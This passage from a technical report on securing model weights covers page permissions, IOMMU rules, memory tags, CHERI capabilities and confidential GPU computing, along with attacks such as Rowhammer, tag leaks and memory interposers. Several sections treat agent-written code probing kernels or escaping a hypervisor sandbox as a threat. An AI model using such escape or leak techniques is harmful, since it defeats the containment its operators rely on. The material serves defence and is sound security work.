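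The inference server could give the host's copy of the weights its own key and disable that key in every thread except the loader's. If a bug made the thread that parses the model's output try to read the weights, the processor would block the read, even though that thread and the loader's belong to the same program. Changing the register takes a single instruction, so the loader can turn access on and off often.

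Any code in the program can run that instruction, including an attacker's. Yang and colleagues scan the program beforehand to ensure that the instruction appears only in one trusted piece of code. Since an attacker might jump straight to it with a different value, the code that follows checks the new value and exits if it's wrong. They also filter system calls that could undermine the keys. Without these measures, protection keys catch accidental reads but would not have stopped the vLLM parser bug, which let an attacker run code on the server. Kernel pages have their own version of protection keys, whose permissions can be changed only in kernel mode. *Erebor* (Zhang, Priolkar and colleagues, 2025) uses it to keep most of a kernel away from its own page tables.

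Page permissions for weights would ideally distinguish between devices, because the GPU needs to read the weights constantly and the CPU doesn't. *Tessera* (Naskar, 2026) proposes this for small devices in which the CPU and an AI accelerator share one memory. The weights stay encrypted in the shared memory, and a circuit decrypts them as they move into a few megabytes of memory on the accelerator. An IOMMU rule allows only the accelerator to read the accelerator's memory. If the CPU tries to read it, it gets an error, even if its kernel's page tables allow the access.

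Nobody has built the chip yet, and it would be hard to scale up. Naskar projects a decryption speed of 22.1 GB per second, close to the limit of the design's memory. Each GPU in the example reads weights at about 7.75 TB per second, so decryption would have to be about 350 times faster to keep up. Naskar acknowledges that the design also depends on trusted firmware setting the IOMMU rule correctly.

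### When the permitted reader leaks

Page permissions depend on who is reading, not on why. An attacker can therefore trick a program that is allowed to read the weights into passing them on, without changing the permissions. Security engineers call such a program a *confused deputy*.

In the simplest case, the server fails to check a length in a request. As it copies data into its reply, it reads past the end of a buffer and into the weights. The processor allows these reads because the server has permission to read both the buffer and the weights.

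The GPU can also copy weights by multiplying them. If **W** is a matrix of weights and **I** is the identity matrix, which has ones on its diagonal and zeros everywhere else, then **WI** = **W**. The GPU reads the weights as it would for any other multiplication and writes an exact copy to an output buffer, which may have much looser permissions. A customer can't request this multiplication through a text interface, but someone who can submit their own work to the GPU from inside the server's process can run it, and page permissions can't distinguish it from inference. Naskar's design helps by giving the accelerator the decryption key only if the application has the right signature, although a signed application can have bugs too.

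A program permitted to read the weights may also leave them in memory when it finishes. If the server releases that memory without clearing it, the next program to receive those pages may be able to read the weights. Lin and colleagues cite earlier attacks that recovered web pages and model outputs from GPU memory in this way. Clearing memory is fast. Overwriting 1 TB would take about 16 milliseconds at the DGX B300's full memory bandwidth. Naskar's accelerator would clear its memory every time it switched between programs, and the whole switch takes 5.4 microseconds on one modelled configuration with 2 MB of memory.

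Page permissions apply regardless of why code reads the weights, so the operator has to reduce the amount of code that runs with access to them. The limit on outbound data from the GPU server then restricts what a confused deputy can send out.

### Second mappings of the same memory

Each page-table entry has its own permission bits, and several entries can point to the same physical page. The server's entry may be read-only while another program's entry allows writing. The Linux kernel normally keeps most physical memory mapped for its own use, so almost every page a program maps also has a second mapping in the kernel.

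Naskar tested how much a second mapping exposes on an NVIDIA Jetson AGX Xavier, a small computer whose CPU and GPU share memory. Naskar loaded three small neural networks, then used a separate program with administrator rights to map the same physical memory again. The program recovered every byte of the weights without exploiting a bug. The computer in the example keeps its weights in separate GPU memory, so the test applies directly only to the copies that pass through the host. An ordinary Linux server may also block this method, since administrators can configure the kernel to prevent direct mappings of physical memory.

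To find second mappings, an auditor has to start from the physical pages, because the server's own page tables show only the server's permissions. The auditor lists every entry that points to a page of weights in the tables of every program, the kernel, the hypervisor, the IOMMU and the GPUs. Any entry that isn't on a short list of expected ones is an error. The audit is another reason to use large pages, because it has to account for 477,000 of them instead of 244 million small ones.

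It's better to refuse a bad mapping when it is first requested. Apple's newer processors do this with the Secure Page Table Monitor, which Steffin and Classen reverse-engineered. The monitor records a type for every page of physical memory. When the kernel requests a new mapping, the monitor checks it against rules about which types can go into which tables.

A hypervisor can enforce a simpler rule by mapping the pages that hold weights in only one virtual machine's second-stage table. Software in the other virtual machines then has no address that leads to those pages. Inside the permitted machine, the guest's kernel can still create any number of mappings to the pages, but none will allow writing if the second-stage entry is read-only.

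### A compromised kernel

An attacker who controls an ordinary kernel can edit its page tables, restore write permission and map the weights into any program. To prevent this, something outside the kernel has to control either the tables or the memory.

Apple's monitor runs at a higher privilege level than the kernel. Steffin and Classen reproduce measurements made on an M1 processor in 2021, when Apple used an earlier version of this protection. The measurements show that the kernel could read the page tables, but only code at that higher level could write to them. The kernel could also read and write ordinary applications' data. This kind of protection stops a compromised kernel from rewriting its page tables, but a thief may be able to take weights from an application's memory without changing those tables.

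Apple also protects the kernel's code with a *locked region*, a range of physical memory where the memory controller rejects all writes after startup. The boot loader puts the kernel in this region. Siguza (2018) describes three hardware fields that control it. Two hold the numbers of the region's first and last pages, and writing to the third locks all three. Before the region is locked, according to comments in Apple's source code, the kernel confirms that every memory controller has the same range, that the range matches the kernel's own records, and that it isn't already locked.

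The memory controller works with physical addresses, so editing page tables doesn't get around the lock. Mickens and colleagues would use a similar mechanism to stop a model from creating new executable code on its own cores.

Weights would suit a locked region. Jain and colleagues note that PyTorch and vLLM put them in large, contiguous blocks of physical memory and leave them there, so two numbers could describe where the weights are on each GPU. The GPU's memory controller would need its own lock, and the company would have to restart the GPU to update the model. The lock also prevents writing but not reading, and the contiguous layout helps a thief who obtains the raw contents of memory, because the weights are already in order. Jain and colleagues therefore want to scramble the layout, which is compatible with locking if the scrambled pieces stay within the locked range.

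A hypervisor can come close to this for host memory without new hardware. When the loader finishes, it makes a hypercall to have the hypervisor remove write permission from the second-stage page table entries for the weights. The hypervisor then refuses any request to restore that permission until the virtual machine restarts. Even if the guest's kernel changes its own page tables, it can't write to the weights.

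Hiding the weights from the guest's kernel is harder because a second-stage table normally applies to the whole virtual machine, so the kernel can read any page the inference server can. The company can reduce the danger by putting the software that handles network traffic in a different virtual machine from the one that holds the weights. An attacker who took over the network-facing machine's kernel would still have no mapping to the weights.

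Second-stage permissions don't protect the copy of the weights in HBM. When a cloud company assigns a whole GPU to a virtual machine, the driver in the guest's kernel controls the GPU's page tables, and the GPU doesn't use the CPU's second-stage table to read its own memory. So an attacker who takes over the guest's kernel can use the driver to read all 1 TB of weights, even if the hypervisor has set every second-stage entry correctly. I think this is the most serious gap in using page permissions to protect a model.

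### Stale translations

The translation lookaside buffer keeps old translations until software removes them. If the kernel makes the pages holding the weights read-only but a processor core still has the earlier translation, programs on that core may still be able to write to the weights. Giving a program access to a page that previously had no valid mapping doesn't cause this problem, because the processor never stores translations that fail.

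To replace a valid translation safely, Arm recommends a procedure called *break-before-make*:

1. The kernel marks the old entry as invalid and waits until the table-walking hardware will see the change.
2. It tells every core that might hold the old translation to discard it.
3. It waits for them to finish.
4. It writes the new entry.

During the procedure, any access to the page fails, so no two cores can use different versions of the mapping. The kernel or hypervisor also has to clear the translations stored in the IOMMU. Some devices handle failed accesses badly, so it's easiest to change permissions before the server starts work.

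Arm processors have an instruction that translates an address and reports the result and its attributes without causing an error. The hypervisor can use it to check a guest's mappings, but a guest's kernel can't use it to inspect the hypervisor's. A more direct test for stale translations is to load the weights, remove write permission and then attempt a write from every core. All the attempts should fail.

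### Access by devices

As Arm points out, second-stage tables, like ordinary page tables, don't restrict a device that copies host memory unless the hypervisor applies the same limits through an IOMMU. A network card may therefore be able to write to a page that is read-only to every program. To test the IOMMU's limits, an engineer can set aside a page that a device shouldn't reach, instruct the device to copy from it, and confirm that the copy fails and the IOMMU reports an error. The engineer should repeat the test for writing and for every device assigned to the virtual machine.

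Even a correct IOMMU has to let the GPU use some host memory, because the driver and the GPU exchange messages there. Lin and colleagues showed how an attacker can exploit this. They used Rowhammer, which causes memory errors through rapid access, to change the page tables of an NVIDIA RTX A6000 workstation GPU. An ordinary program could then read other programs' GPU memory, including the weights of a language model. With the IOMMU on, the program also put false data in the buffers that the GPU shares with its driver. The driver trusted this data, which gave the attackers full control of the host.

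The first part of the attack required the GPU's error correction to be off, and nobody had yet demonstrated Rowhammer on server GPUs with HBM. But the weakness in the driver doesn't depend on the GPU model, and Lin and colleagues confirmed it on two other models by simulating the memory errors. They recommend that the driver copy everything it receives from the GPU into a separate buffer and check it before use.

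## Adding memory tags where page permissions are too coarse

Page permissions can't separate two objects on the same page. An inference server keeps many small objects in host memory, such as requests, tool names and unfinished replies, and dozens of them can share one 4 KiB page. If a bug makes the server write past the end of one object into the next, the MMU allows the write because both objects have the same permissions.

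*Memory tags* control access to regions smaller than a page. Each small piece of memory and each pointer has a label, and the processor allows an access only if the two labels match. In *ARM Memory Tagging Extension and How It Improves C/C++ Memory Safety*, Serebryany (2019) thought that Arm's version, the *Memory Tagging Extension* (MTE), could be the biggest improvement since page protection.

### How Arm's tags work

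MTE divides physical memory into 16-byte *granules*, 256 to a 4 KiB page, and gives each one a 4-bit tag with 16 possible values. A pointer's tag occupies bits 56 to 59 of the virtual address (Frascino and Marinas, 2020, *Memory Tagging Extension (MTE) in AArch64 Linux*). The processor ignores those bits when it translates the address.

The memory allocator, the code that hands out memory within a program, chooses the tags. When the server requests 64 bytes, the allocator picks a tag, writes it to four granules and returns a pointer with the same tag. The processor then compares the two tags every time the server uses the pointer. When the server frees the memory, the allocator changes the granules' tag, so an old pointer to them should no longer work.

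Most programs need no changes to their own code, but their allocator has to support tags. Kaushik, Madhav and colleagues (2025) had to replace the usual allocator of Redis, a popular database, before testing it in *Optimized Memory Tagging on AmpereOne® Processors*.

If the tags differ, a processor in *synchronous* mode stops the access and reports which instruction caused the error. In *asynchronous* mode, it lets the access go ahead and sets a flag, which the operating system normally checks at the program's next system call. According to *ARM MTE Performance in Practice (Extended Version)* (Noh, Wang and colleagues, 2026), this check usually catches the error before it affects anything outside the program, but not if the program shares memory with something else.

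That exception matters on a GPU server because a program can send work to a GPU by writing to memory they share, without making a system call. A corrupted command could therefore reach the GPU before the kernel checks the flag, so an inference server should use synchronous mode. Some Arm processors also offer a mixed mode that checks reads synchronously and writes asynchronously, but Noh and colleagues point out that writes cause most memory corruption.

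### A buffer overflow with and without tags

Suppose the server copies a tool name from a customer's request into a 64-byte buffer without checking the name's length. The next object in memory is a record of the reply the server is about to send. The record begins with the 8-byte address of the reply's text, followed by the text's length, also 8 bytes. An attacker sends an 80-byte name.

Without tags, the first 64 bytes fill the buffer and the last 16 replace the address and length in the record. The server then sends the attacker whatever is at the new address, which could be a decryption key or some weights still in host memory. Page permissions allow every step, because the server has write access to the record and read access to the key.

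With tags, the allocator might give the buffer tag 5 and the record tag 9. The server writes the first 64 bytes through a pointer with tag 5. The 65th byte falls in a granule with tag 9, so the processor stops the write before it changes the record, and the kernel ends the program.

If the buffer were 40 bytes long, it would take up three granules, or 48 bytes, and the processor wouldn't detect an overflow of up to 8 bytes. Those bytes are usually empty padding, so the overflow does little harm, but the bug that caused it can go undetected. *NanoTag* (Li, Ye and colleagues, 2025) presents software that uses MTE to detect overflows to the exact byte.

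Tags also can't detect an overflow from one part of an object into another. Apple's *Memory Integrity Enforcement*, which describes the company's own tagging system, calls such bugs extremely rare. They may be more common in programs that request one large block of memory and divide it up themselves, because the allocator treats the whole block as one object.

### How often a wrong pointer gets through

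An allocator can always give neighbouring objects different tags, so tags can catch every overflow that runs into the next object. But an attacker may be able to skip the neighbour and reach a distant object, or use an old pointer after the allocator has given the memory a new random tag. In either case, the pointer's tag has a 1 in 16 chance of matching the memory's tag.

If the attacker can try *n* times and the tags are random each time, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (15/16)^*n*.

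| Attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 6% |
| 3 | 18% |
| 11 | 51% |
| 16 | 64% |
| 36 | 90% |

In synchronous mode, every failed attempt crashes the program and leaves a record. The operator can use those crashes to limit retries, for example by blocking an account after its requests cause three crashes. If the operator restarts the server automatically instead, the attacker will probably get in. Restarting with the same tags is even worse, because an attacker who can set the pointer's tag needs at most 16 attempts to try them all.

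A crash in the process that controls the GPUs may also force it to reload 1 TB of weights, which takes almost two minutes at the speed given earlier, even from the page cache. An attacker could then keep the service offline by repeatedly triggering a bug that tags catch. Running the code that parses requests in a separate process avoids this, since that process can restart without reloading the model.

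Kaushik and colleagues cite a Microsoft analysis of how many memory-safety vulnerabilities MTE would affect. About 13% were overflows into the next object, which tags can always stop. Another 26% involved using memory after the program had freed it, and 27% involved reaching a more distant object. The remaining third or so were of other kinds. By these figures, tags would stop the first attempt to exploit about 63% of the vulnerabilities.

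### What tags cost

Memory tags add four bits for every 128 bits of data, or 3.1%, so tagging 1 TB requires 31 GB. In Arm's reference design, the processor sets this space aside at startup for all the memory that software might tag. A server with 2 TB of host memory would lose about 60 GB.

There's little reason to tag the weights themselves. A 1 TB block would have 62.5 billion 16-byte granules with the same tag, and unmapped pages can already guard its edges. Tags are more useful on the small objects used to handle requests.

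AmpereOne, a server processor with up to 192 Arm cores, stores tags without taking up ordinary memory. Servers already store extra bits alongside their data to detect and correct memory errors, and AmpereOne uses two bytes of this space for tags for every 64 bytes of data. Kaushik and colleagues, who work for its manufacturer, report no loss of error detection and almost no loss of error correction. The processor also fetches the tag and the data together, while Arm's reference design reads memory twice.

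Most of their server tests slowed by 5% or less with synchronous checking on, and the nginx web server became 2% faster. On a standard set of processor tests with all 192 cores busy, the average slowdown was 7.6%, and a test based on the GCC compiler slowed by 30%. GCC requests and releases many small pieces of memory, and the allocator has to tag each one. An inference server also creates small objects for each request, but the customer may not notice the delay because the GPUs take at least 16 milliseconds to produce a token.

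The slowdown depends heavily on the processor. Noh and colleagues measured an average slowdown of 2% on Apple's M5, but one test took 6.64 times as long on the fastest core of Google's Pixel 8 phone, because in synchronous mode that core handles writes one at a time.

Tags may also affect customers who don't use them. When a cloud company turns on tagging for one tenant on an AmpereOne processor, the processor has to preserve tags for everyone on the machine. In most of the tests by Kaushik and colleagues, this reduced the other programs' performance by 0% to 6%.

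### What tags can't control

Tags catch mistakes in trusted software but don't confine code that can set its own pointers. Any code running inside the server can put any tag into a pointer, so it can try all 16 or read the correct one from memory with an ordinary instruction. Noh and colleagues also tried using tags to speed up software sandboxes and found no clear advantage over existing methods.

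Memory tags would not have stopped attacks through the vLLM parser bug, because the code it let in could use the server's valid pointers without causing a memory error. Tags also don't protect against the cloud operator.

Memory tags are more useful in kernels and hypervisors. Code that an agent writes can send these programs any request, but it can't choose the pointers they use internally. If a malformed request triggers an overflow in the hypervisor, a tag mismatch can stop the agent's code before it escapes. One hypervisor may run many tenants' virtual machines on a cloud server, so Kaushik and colleagues argue that it has to check tags in synchronous mode, which stops these errors immediately.

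Network cards and GPUs don't check the tags either when they copy data into host memory. AmpereOne's designers ask that software either avoid sharing tagged memory with devices or preserve the tags around each transfer. Noh and colleagues also tested tags as a way to avoid copying shared data. A program that receives data in shared memory normally copies it before checking it, so that the sender can't change it after the check. Changing the memory's tag removes the sender's access without a copy, and was up to 8.7% faster on most cores. But it wouldn't stop a GPU from changing the data, so a driver still needs to make the copy that Lin and colleagues recommend.

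### CHERI's unforgeable pointers

*CHERI*, which researchers at the University of Cambridge and SRI International began developing in 2010, limits the pointers that code can make. It replaces ordinary pointers with *capabilities*, each containing an address, the bounds of the memory it can reach, and permissions such as reading or writing. A capability takes up 128 bits on a 64-bit processor, plus a separate validity bit that the hardware keeps and programs can't set directly.

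A program can make a new capability only from one it already has, and the new one can't reach more memory or allow more kinds of access than the original. If the program writes ordinary data over a capability, the hardware clears the validity bit and the processor won't use the overwritten value as a pointer.

In the overflow example, the capability for the buffer would cover exactly 64 bytes, so the processor would always block a write to the 65th. Even if the attacker found another way to overwrite the address in the reply record, the new bytes wouldn't form a valid capability, and the server couldn't use them to reach the key. Neither protection depends on a secret, so retrying doesn't help the attacker.

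CHERI can also confine code within a program. The server could give its parser capabilities for only the model's text and an output buffer. An attacker who took over the parser could then run any instruction in it but would have no pointer to the rest of the server's memory. This requires engineers to divide the server into compartments and keep the parser from calling anything with wider access.

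CHERI's validity bits take up less space than MTE's tags, at one bit per 16 bytes, or 7.8 GB for 1 TB. But pointers double in size, and developers have to recompile their programs and sometimes change them. CHERI also needs extra software to find and cancel old capabilities before the allocator reuses memory. Arm built a CHERI processor, Morello, but only as a research prototype. MTE protects less but works with most existing software, which is probably why it reached commercial products first.

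### Leaked tags and Apple's remedies

Random tags protect a program only while the attacker doesn't know them. In *TikTag*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024) learned the tags through speculative execution, in which a processor runs instructions that may turn out not to be needed. A wrong guess about a tag during speculation doesn't crash the program, but it can affect timing. Their method leaked a tag in less than four seconds with a success rate above 95%, and they used it to bypass MTE in the Chrome browser and the Linux kernel. An attacker who can do this no longer has to rely on a 1 in 16 chance of matching the tag.

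The leak is probably more dangerous on the agent's machines than on the GPU server, because agent-generated code can run its own timing measurements against the kernel, while a customer of the inference server can only send text and wait for replies.

Gorter, Kroes and colleagues found that attackers can deduce random tags. One remedy is their system StickyTags, which gives memory a fixed pattern of tags and doesn't rely on secrecy. Nearby objects always have different tags, so the processor catches overflows between them even if the attacker knows the pattern. A fixed pattern protects less against pointers to freed memory, because memory keeps its tag when the allocator reuses it.

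Apple kept random tags and tried to stop them from leaking. Its system, Memory Integrity Enforcement, arrived with the iPhone 17 in September 2025 and covers the kernel and more than 70 other programs. Apple designed the processor so that tag values can't influence speculative execution, which closes the leak that Kim and colleagues used. The system also frequently reseeds the generator that picks the tags, to make them harder to predict.

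Speculative execution can also leak a tag as ordinary data when the processor mispredicts a branch. Apple limited how much memory each such leak can reach. It estimates that an attacker would typically need at least 25 suitable pieces of code to make an exploit work more than 95% of the time, unless one of them is related to the bug.

Apple's allocators put objects of different types on separate pages, and the tags then separate objects of the same type. Apple also worked with Arm on a stricter version of MTE. In the original, the processor doesn't check accesses to untagged memory, such as a program's global variables, so an attacker can aim an overflow there instead. The stricter version blocks such accesses when they start from a pointer to tagged memory.

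Apple's security researchers attacked the design for five years. They tried to rebuild earlier real-world attacks on iPhones, replacing the bugs that no longer worked, but couldn't make any of the attacks succeed.

In May 2026, the security company Calif announced that it had taken full control of macOS on an M5 Mac with the protection on, starting from an ordinary user account. It used two bugs, which it found with help from Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, and had a working attack six days after finding them. Calif withheld the details until Apple could fix the bugs, so it isn't clear from the announcement whether Calif learned the tags or avoided them. Tags make many bugs useless to an attacker, but they may provide less protection if AI models can quickly find more bugs to try.

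### Which processors have tags

AmpereOne, launched in 2024, was the first data-centre processor with MTE. It could run the agent's sandboxes, but the example's DGX B300 servers have Intel processors, which don't have memory tags yet.

Intel and AMD are developing a shared design called ChkTag. Evangelista writes in *ChkTag*, Intel's introduction to the plan, that the design will suit applications, kernels, hypervisors and firmware, and that developers will be able to choose which memory accesses to check. ChkTag keeps tags in virtual memory, and the system can often wait to allocate space for them until a program needs it, so a server may not have to reserve 3% of its memory at startup. In 2026 Phoronix reported that Intel had begun preparing Linux for ChkTag on future processors. Until those processors arrive, the company can test its server with software tools that check every access,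 but these tools are usually too slow for production.

Phones have had tags for longer, though not always turned on. Google introduced MTE with the Pixel 8 in 2023 but left it off by default. In September 2026, the developers of GrapheneOS, a security-focused version of Android, found that the Pixel 11 had basic hardware support that its firmware disabled. According to Privacy Guides' *Pixel 11 Has Hardware MTE Support, "May Still Be Usable" for GrapheneOS* (2026), the developers suspected that Google had removed most of the hardware that made tag checks fast, to save money. A cloud customer should test that tag checking works on the machines it rents, because the processor's name doesn't guarantee it.

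### GPU memory

Tags on the host's processor don't cover the GPU's own memory, and GPU memory tagging seems to exist only in research designs. GPU programs have the same kinds of bugs as other C++ programs. *GPUArmor* (Ibn Ziad, Damani and colleagues, 2025) cites an attack that used a buffer overflow on a GPU to make a machine-learning model less accurate.

Tagging every granule would use a lot of expensive memory. Ibn Ziad and colleagues at NVIDIA describe an earlier design called LAK, which uses an 8-bit tag for every 16 bytes, and a software tool called cuCatch, which stores 32 bits for every 32 bytes. Their own design, GPUArmor, records only the start and size of each allocation. The last row below assumes 1,000 allocations for the weights and 16 bytes per record.

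| Design | Extra memory for 1 TB of weights |
|---|---|
| LAK | 63 GB |
| cuCatch | 125 GB |
| GPUArmor | 16 KB |

GPUArmor looks up the record and checks that each access falls within the allocation. In simulations, it slowed 28 GPU programs by 2.3% on average. The programs came from areas such as scientific computing and graphics, and none was a language model.

Another proposal, for GPUs, embeds the tags in the memory's error-correction bits, as AmpereOne does, so it needs no extra memory. But it can miss a wrong tag if the same piece of memory also has an error. Ibn Ziad and colleagues warn that an attacker could deliberately cause such errors with Rowhammer, the technique Lin and colleagues used against GPU page tables.

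Checks like these would be more useful for the writable key-value cache, which holds many customers' conversations, than for read-only weights. vLLM reserves one large area for the cache and divides it into blocks itself. A check on whole allocations would therefore miss an overflow from one customer's block into another's, unless the server gave the GPU each block's boundaries.

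## Hiding weights from the host with confidential computing

The cloud company controls the hypervisor, so it can read the example model's weights in host memory despite page permissions and memory tags. With *confidential computing*, the processor prevents this by encrypting a virtual machine's memory and blocking the hypervisor from using it.

Intel TDX (Trust Domain Extensions) and AMD SEV-SNP (Secure Encrypted Virtualization with Secure Nested Paging) both create a *confidential virtual machine*, a trusted execution environment (TEE) that covers an entire virtual machine. NVIDIA's confidential computing mode extends the protection to GPUs, but it requires TDX or SEV-SNP on the CPU.

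### Loading the weights, step by step

The cloud company first starts a confidential virtual machine. On an Intel processor, the TDX module, a small program signed by Intel, controls the machine's second-stage page table. The hypervisor can still assign and reclaim pages, but Zhang and colleagues explain that it can't read or change the machine's private memory. The host and its devices can access the machine's shared memory, but only the guest can request that a private page become shared. In an ordinary virtual machine, the host could read the weights as soon as the loader decrypted them, and none of the later steps would prevent this.

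As the machine starts, the processor measures it by hashing its initial contents, such as the firmware and the disk image. Without this measurement, the host could change the loader to copy the decryption key, and the key server could not detect the change. The measurement covers only the initial contents, so each stage of the software must also check the signature of whatever it loads next.

The loader then needs to check the GPU. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes how the GPU proves its identity with a key built into the chip and runs only firmware that NVIDIA has signed. The driver and the GPU's firmware agree on a session key through a Diffie-Hellman exchange, which keeps the key secret even if someone is watching the connection. If the loader skipped the GPU check, the host could give it a GPU with confidential mode turned off,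 and the loader would send that GPU 1 TB of readable weights.

Now the loader can ask for the decryption key. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* sets out the exchange:

1. A program inside the confidential virtual machine contacts the key server.
2. It sends signed evidence from the CPU and the GPU.
3. The key server passes the evidence to an attestation service.
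4. The attestation service compares the measurements with a list of approved values, and may ask Intel or NVIDIA to check the evidence about their own chips.
5. If everything matches, the key server returns a token.
6. The program uses the token to request the key, which the server delivers into the protected memory.
7. The loader decrypts the weights there.

A key server that skipped the comparison would give the key to anyone who asked. The list of approved values needs as much protection as the key, because anyone who can edit it can approve a loader that steals the weights. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* lists a compromised key-release administrator among the threats that confidential computing doesn't cover. The company also has to remove old loader versions from the list, or the host could start one with a known flaw and still receive the key.

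The weights must next move from the CPU to the GPU, which can't read the virtual machine's private memory. The driver encrypts the weights and puts them in a *bounce buffer*, a staging area in shared memory. The GPU copies the ciphertext over the PCIe connection and decrypts it on arrival, so a device on that connection can't read the weights. The encryption uses a different 96-bit number for each message, so identical messages produce different ciphertexts. A cryptographic tag reveals any change to a message, so the host can't alter weights in transit and damage the model undetected. Both ends also count messages, so an attacker can't record one and send it again.

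Encryption makes loading slower. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports transfer rates to each GPU of 10 GB per second in one test and 3.5 GB per second in another, compared with 51.6 GB per second without protection. Each GPU in the example needs 125 GB, so loading all eight at once would take between 12 and 36 seconds instead of 2.4. The delay hardly matters for a service that loads its model once and runs for weeks.

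A newer method avoids the bounce buffer by encrypting the PCIe connection in hardware and letting the GPU read private memory directly. The CPU, the GPU and any PCIe switch between them must all support it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a third arrangement, in which only the GPU can obtain the decryption key and the CPU forwards ciphertext it can't read. Readable weights would then not appear in the CPU's memory.

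While the model is serving requests, the GPU turns off its debugging connections and performance counters, which could reveal what it is computing. NVIDIA's developer mode encrypts traffic as usual but leaves the counters on, so the key server should refuse a GPU in that mode. When the virtual machine shuts down, the GPU clears its state and destroys the session keys. Otherwise, the next tenant might find weights in its memory.

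Confidential computing protects the secrecy of the weights but does not guarantee the availability of the service, because the cloud company can still switch the server off or cut its network connection.

### What each chip encrypts and what it only guards

The chips use encryption in some places and access control in others. Encryption protects data even from someone who obtains the raw contents of memory, while access control protects it only when an attacker has to go through the hardware that checks access.

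| Where the weights are | Encrypted? | What blocks other software |
|---|---|---|
| Host memory, Intel TDX | Yes | Second-stage table that the TDX module controls |
| Host memory, AMD SEV-SNP | Yes | Processor's record of which machine owns each page |
| PCIe connection to the GPU | Yes | Session key |
| NVLink between Hopper GPUs | No | Assignment of all eight GPUs to one virtual machine |
| NVLink between Blackwell GPUs | Yes | Session keys |
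| HBM on Hopper and Blackwell GPUs | Apparently not | Access checks in the GPU |

AMD's ownership record stops the hypervisor from changing a confidential virtual machine's memory, but on older processors the hypervisor can still read the ciphertext. A newer feature, Ciphertext Hiding, blocks those reads.

The last row of the table matters most for a running model, and the sources disagree about it. Jain and colleagues say the weights are stored in HBM as plaintext because encrypting every read would slow the GPU too much. Asad and Grunseid say the weights stay encrypted even in GPU memory, but they tested only performance, not security.

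NVIDIA's descriptions mostly support Jain and colleagues. Nertney and Mandakolathur write that the GPU encrypts everything that enters or leaves it and decrypts the data before processing it. They mention keys that encrypt "GPU memories", but describe no encryption between the GPU's processor and its HBM. NVIDIA engineers writing in ACM Queue describe a protected region of the H100's memory where the GPU can process data at full speed. By contrast, NVIDIA's release notes for the RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition state that NVIDIA encrypts traffic between that GPU and its external memory chips. Those chips sit on the circuit board, where an attacker could probe their wiring much more easily than that of HBM, which sits inside the GPU's package.

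For the newer Rubin chips, NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* promises protection for GPU memory across a whole rack of Vera Rubin GPUs. "Protection" could mean either encryption or access control. A company planning to keep weights on Rubin GPUs should ask NVIDIA which it is and, until it gets an answer, assume that anyone who gets past the access checks can read the weights.

The host can also see some of the context around the encrypted commands that the driver sends to the GPU. The security study *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* found that NVIDIA encrypts the commands themselves but not the bookkeeping data of the queue that carries them. The study concluded that NVIDIA's design secures bulk data such as weights, but that its proprietary parts remain hard for outsiders to analyse.

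### How much it slows the service

Asad and Grunseid ran each workload twice on the same server, which had an Intel Xeon 6767P processor and eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs. They changed only whether TDX and the GPU's confidential mode were on.

| Workload | GPUs | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|
| 229-billion-parameter MiniMax-M2.7, tuned software, 2,048-token replies | 4 | 1.5% |
| The same | 8 | About 3% |
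| The same, with 256-token replies | 8 | 14% |
| Qwen3-8B, unmodified SGLang server | 1 | 34–39% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, patched SGLang server, 256-token replies | 1 | Under 1% |
| Training models of 41 and 43 billion parameters | 8 | 10–13% |

The calculations on the GPU were almost as fast as before. Most of the cost came from the messages around them, in two places.

Encryption adds about 12 microseconds each time the CPU submits work to the GPU, so the delay in each step of text generation is roughly proportional to the number of submissions. The vLLM server made about 185 submissions per step, which added 2.3 milliseconds to a step that took 4.5 milliseconds without encryption. Software can avoid most of this delay with a *CUDA graph*, which records a sequence of GPU operations and submits them all at once. In a synthetic test, capturing a whole step in one graph reduced the slowdown from 141%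 to 4%.

On a server with all eight GPUs in confidential mode, each submission took 31 microseconds longer. If the example model's server also made 185 submissions per step, the delays would add 5.7 milliseconds to a step that takes at least 16 milliseconds, so better software matters a lot even for a very large model.

The unmodified SGLang server lost time for a related reason. It normally copies each token back to the CPU while the GPU works on the next one, but in confidential mode the GPU had to wait for the copy to finish. A patch that moved the copying to a separate worker removed nearly all the loss.

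The remaining overhead comes from encrypting traffic between GPUs, which reduced NVLink bandwidth by 10% to 18%. GPUs exchange the most data while processing a customer's input, before the first token of the reply, so this overhead adds more time per token when the reply is short. That could be a problem for coding agents, which often read a long conversation and answer with one short command. The server can avoid some of this processing by keeping the earlier conversation in its key-value cache.

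These differences explain much of the disagreement between published figures. Jain and colleagues cite a latency increase of 10% to 20% from earlier studies and give it as a reason that most companies don't use confidential computing. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) reports that Zhu and colleagues found transfers between the CPU and GPU to be an important source of overhead on NVIDIA's older Hopper GPUs. Martinez Ibarra and colleagues included the time to swap models, so the slow encrypted transfers count repeatedly in their results. Measurement mistakes can matter just as much. Asad and Grunseid first recorded a 16% loss on a workload that actually lost 2%, because an earlier program had left the GPU in a bad state.

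Confidential.ai and NVIDIA both have an interest in reporting low overheads. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which sells this kind of service, and NVIDIA, which reported minimal overheads for Qwen 3.5 on Blackwell, sells the chips. But the paired tests also show losses of nearly 40% and identify the settings that caused them, so another company can repeat the comparison on its own server.

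### Attacks on the memory bus and on attestation

In 2025, researchers published three attacks that use an *interposer*, a small circuit board that fits between a memory module and its slot. In 2026, another attack obtained AMD's attestation secrets with software alone.

| Attack | What the attacker needs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| WireTap (2025) | Interposer on DDR4 memory | Secrets from Intel SGX, an older kind of TEE |
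| Battering RAM (2025) | Low-cost interposer on DDR4 memory | Secrets from protected memory |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Interposer on DDR5 memory, for under $1,000 | Intel attestation key, signing keys on AMD, false GPU attestation |
| MilanLaunchy and BadFuse (2026) | Software on an AMD EPYC Milan server | Root seed of the attestation keys |

Battering RAM makes two memory addresses point to the same location, so an attacker can reach protected memory through an address that looks harmless. TEE.fail only records the encrypted traffic. According to *TEE Anchor* (2026), both attacks work because processors encrypt memory using the key and the physical address but nothing that changes over time. Writing the same data to the same address twice therefore produces the same ciphertext.

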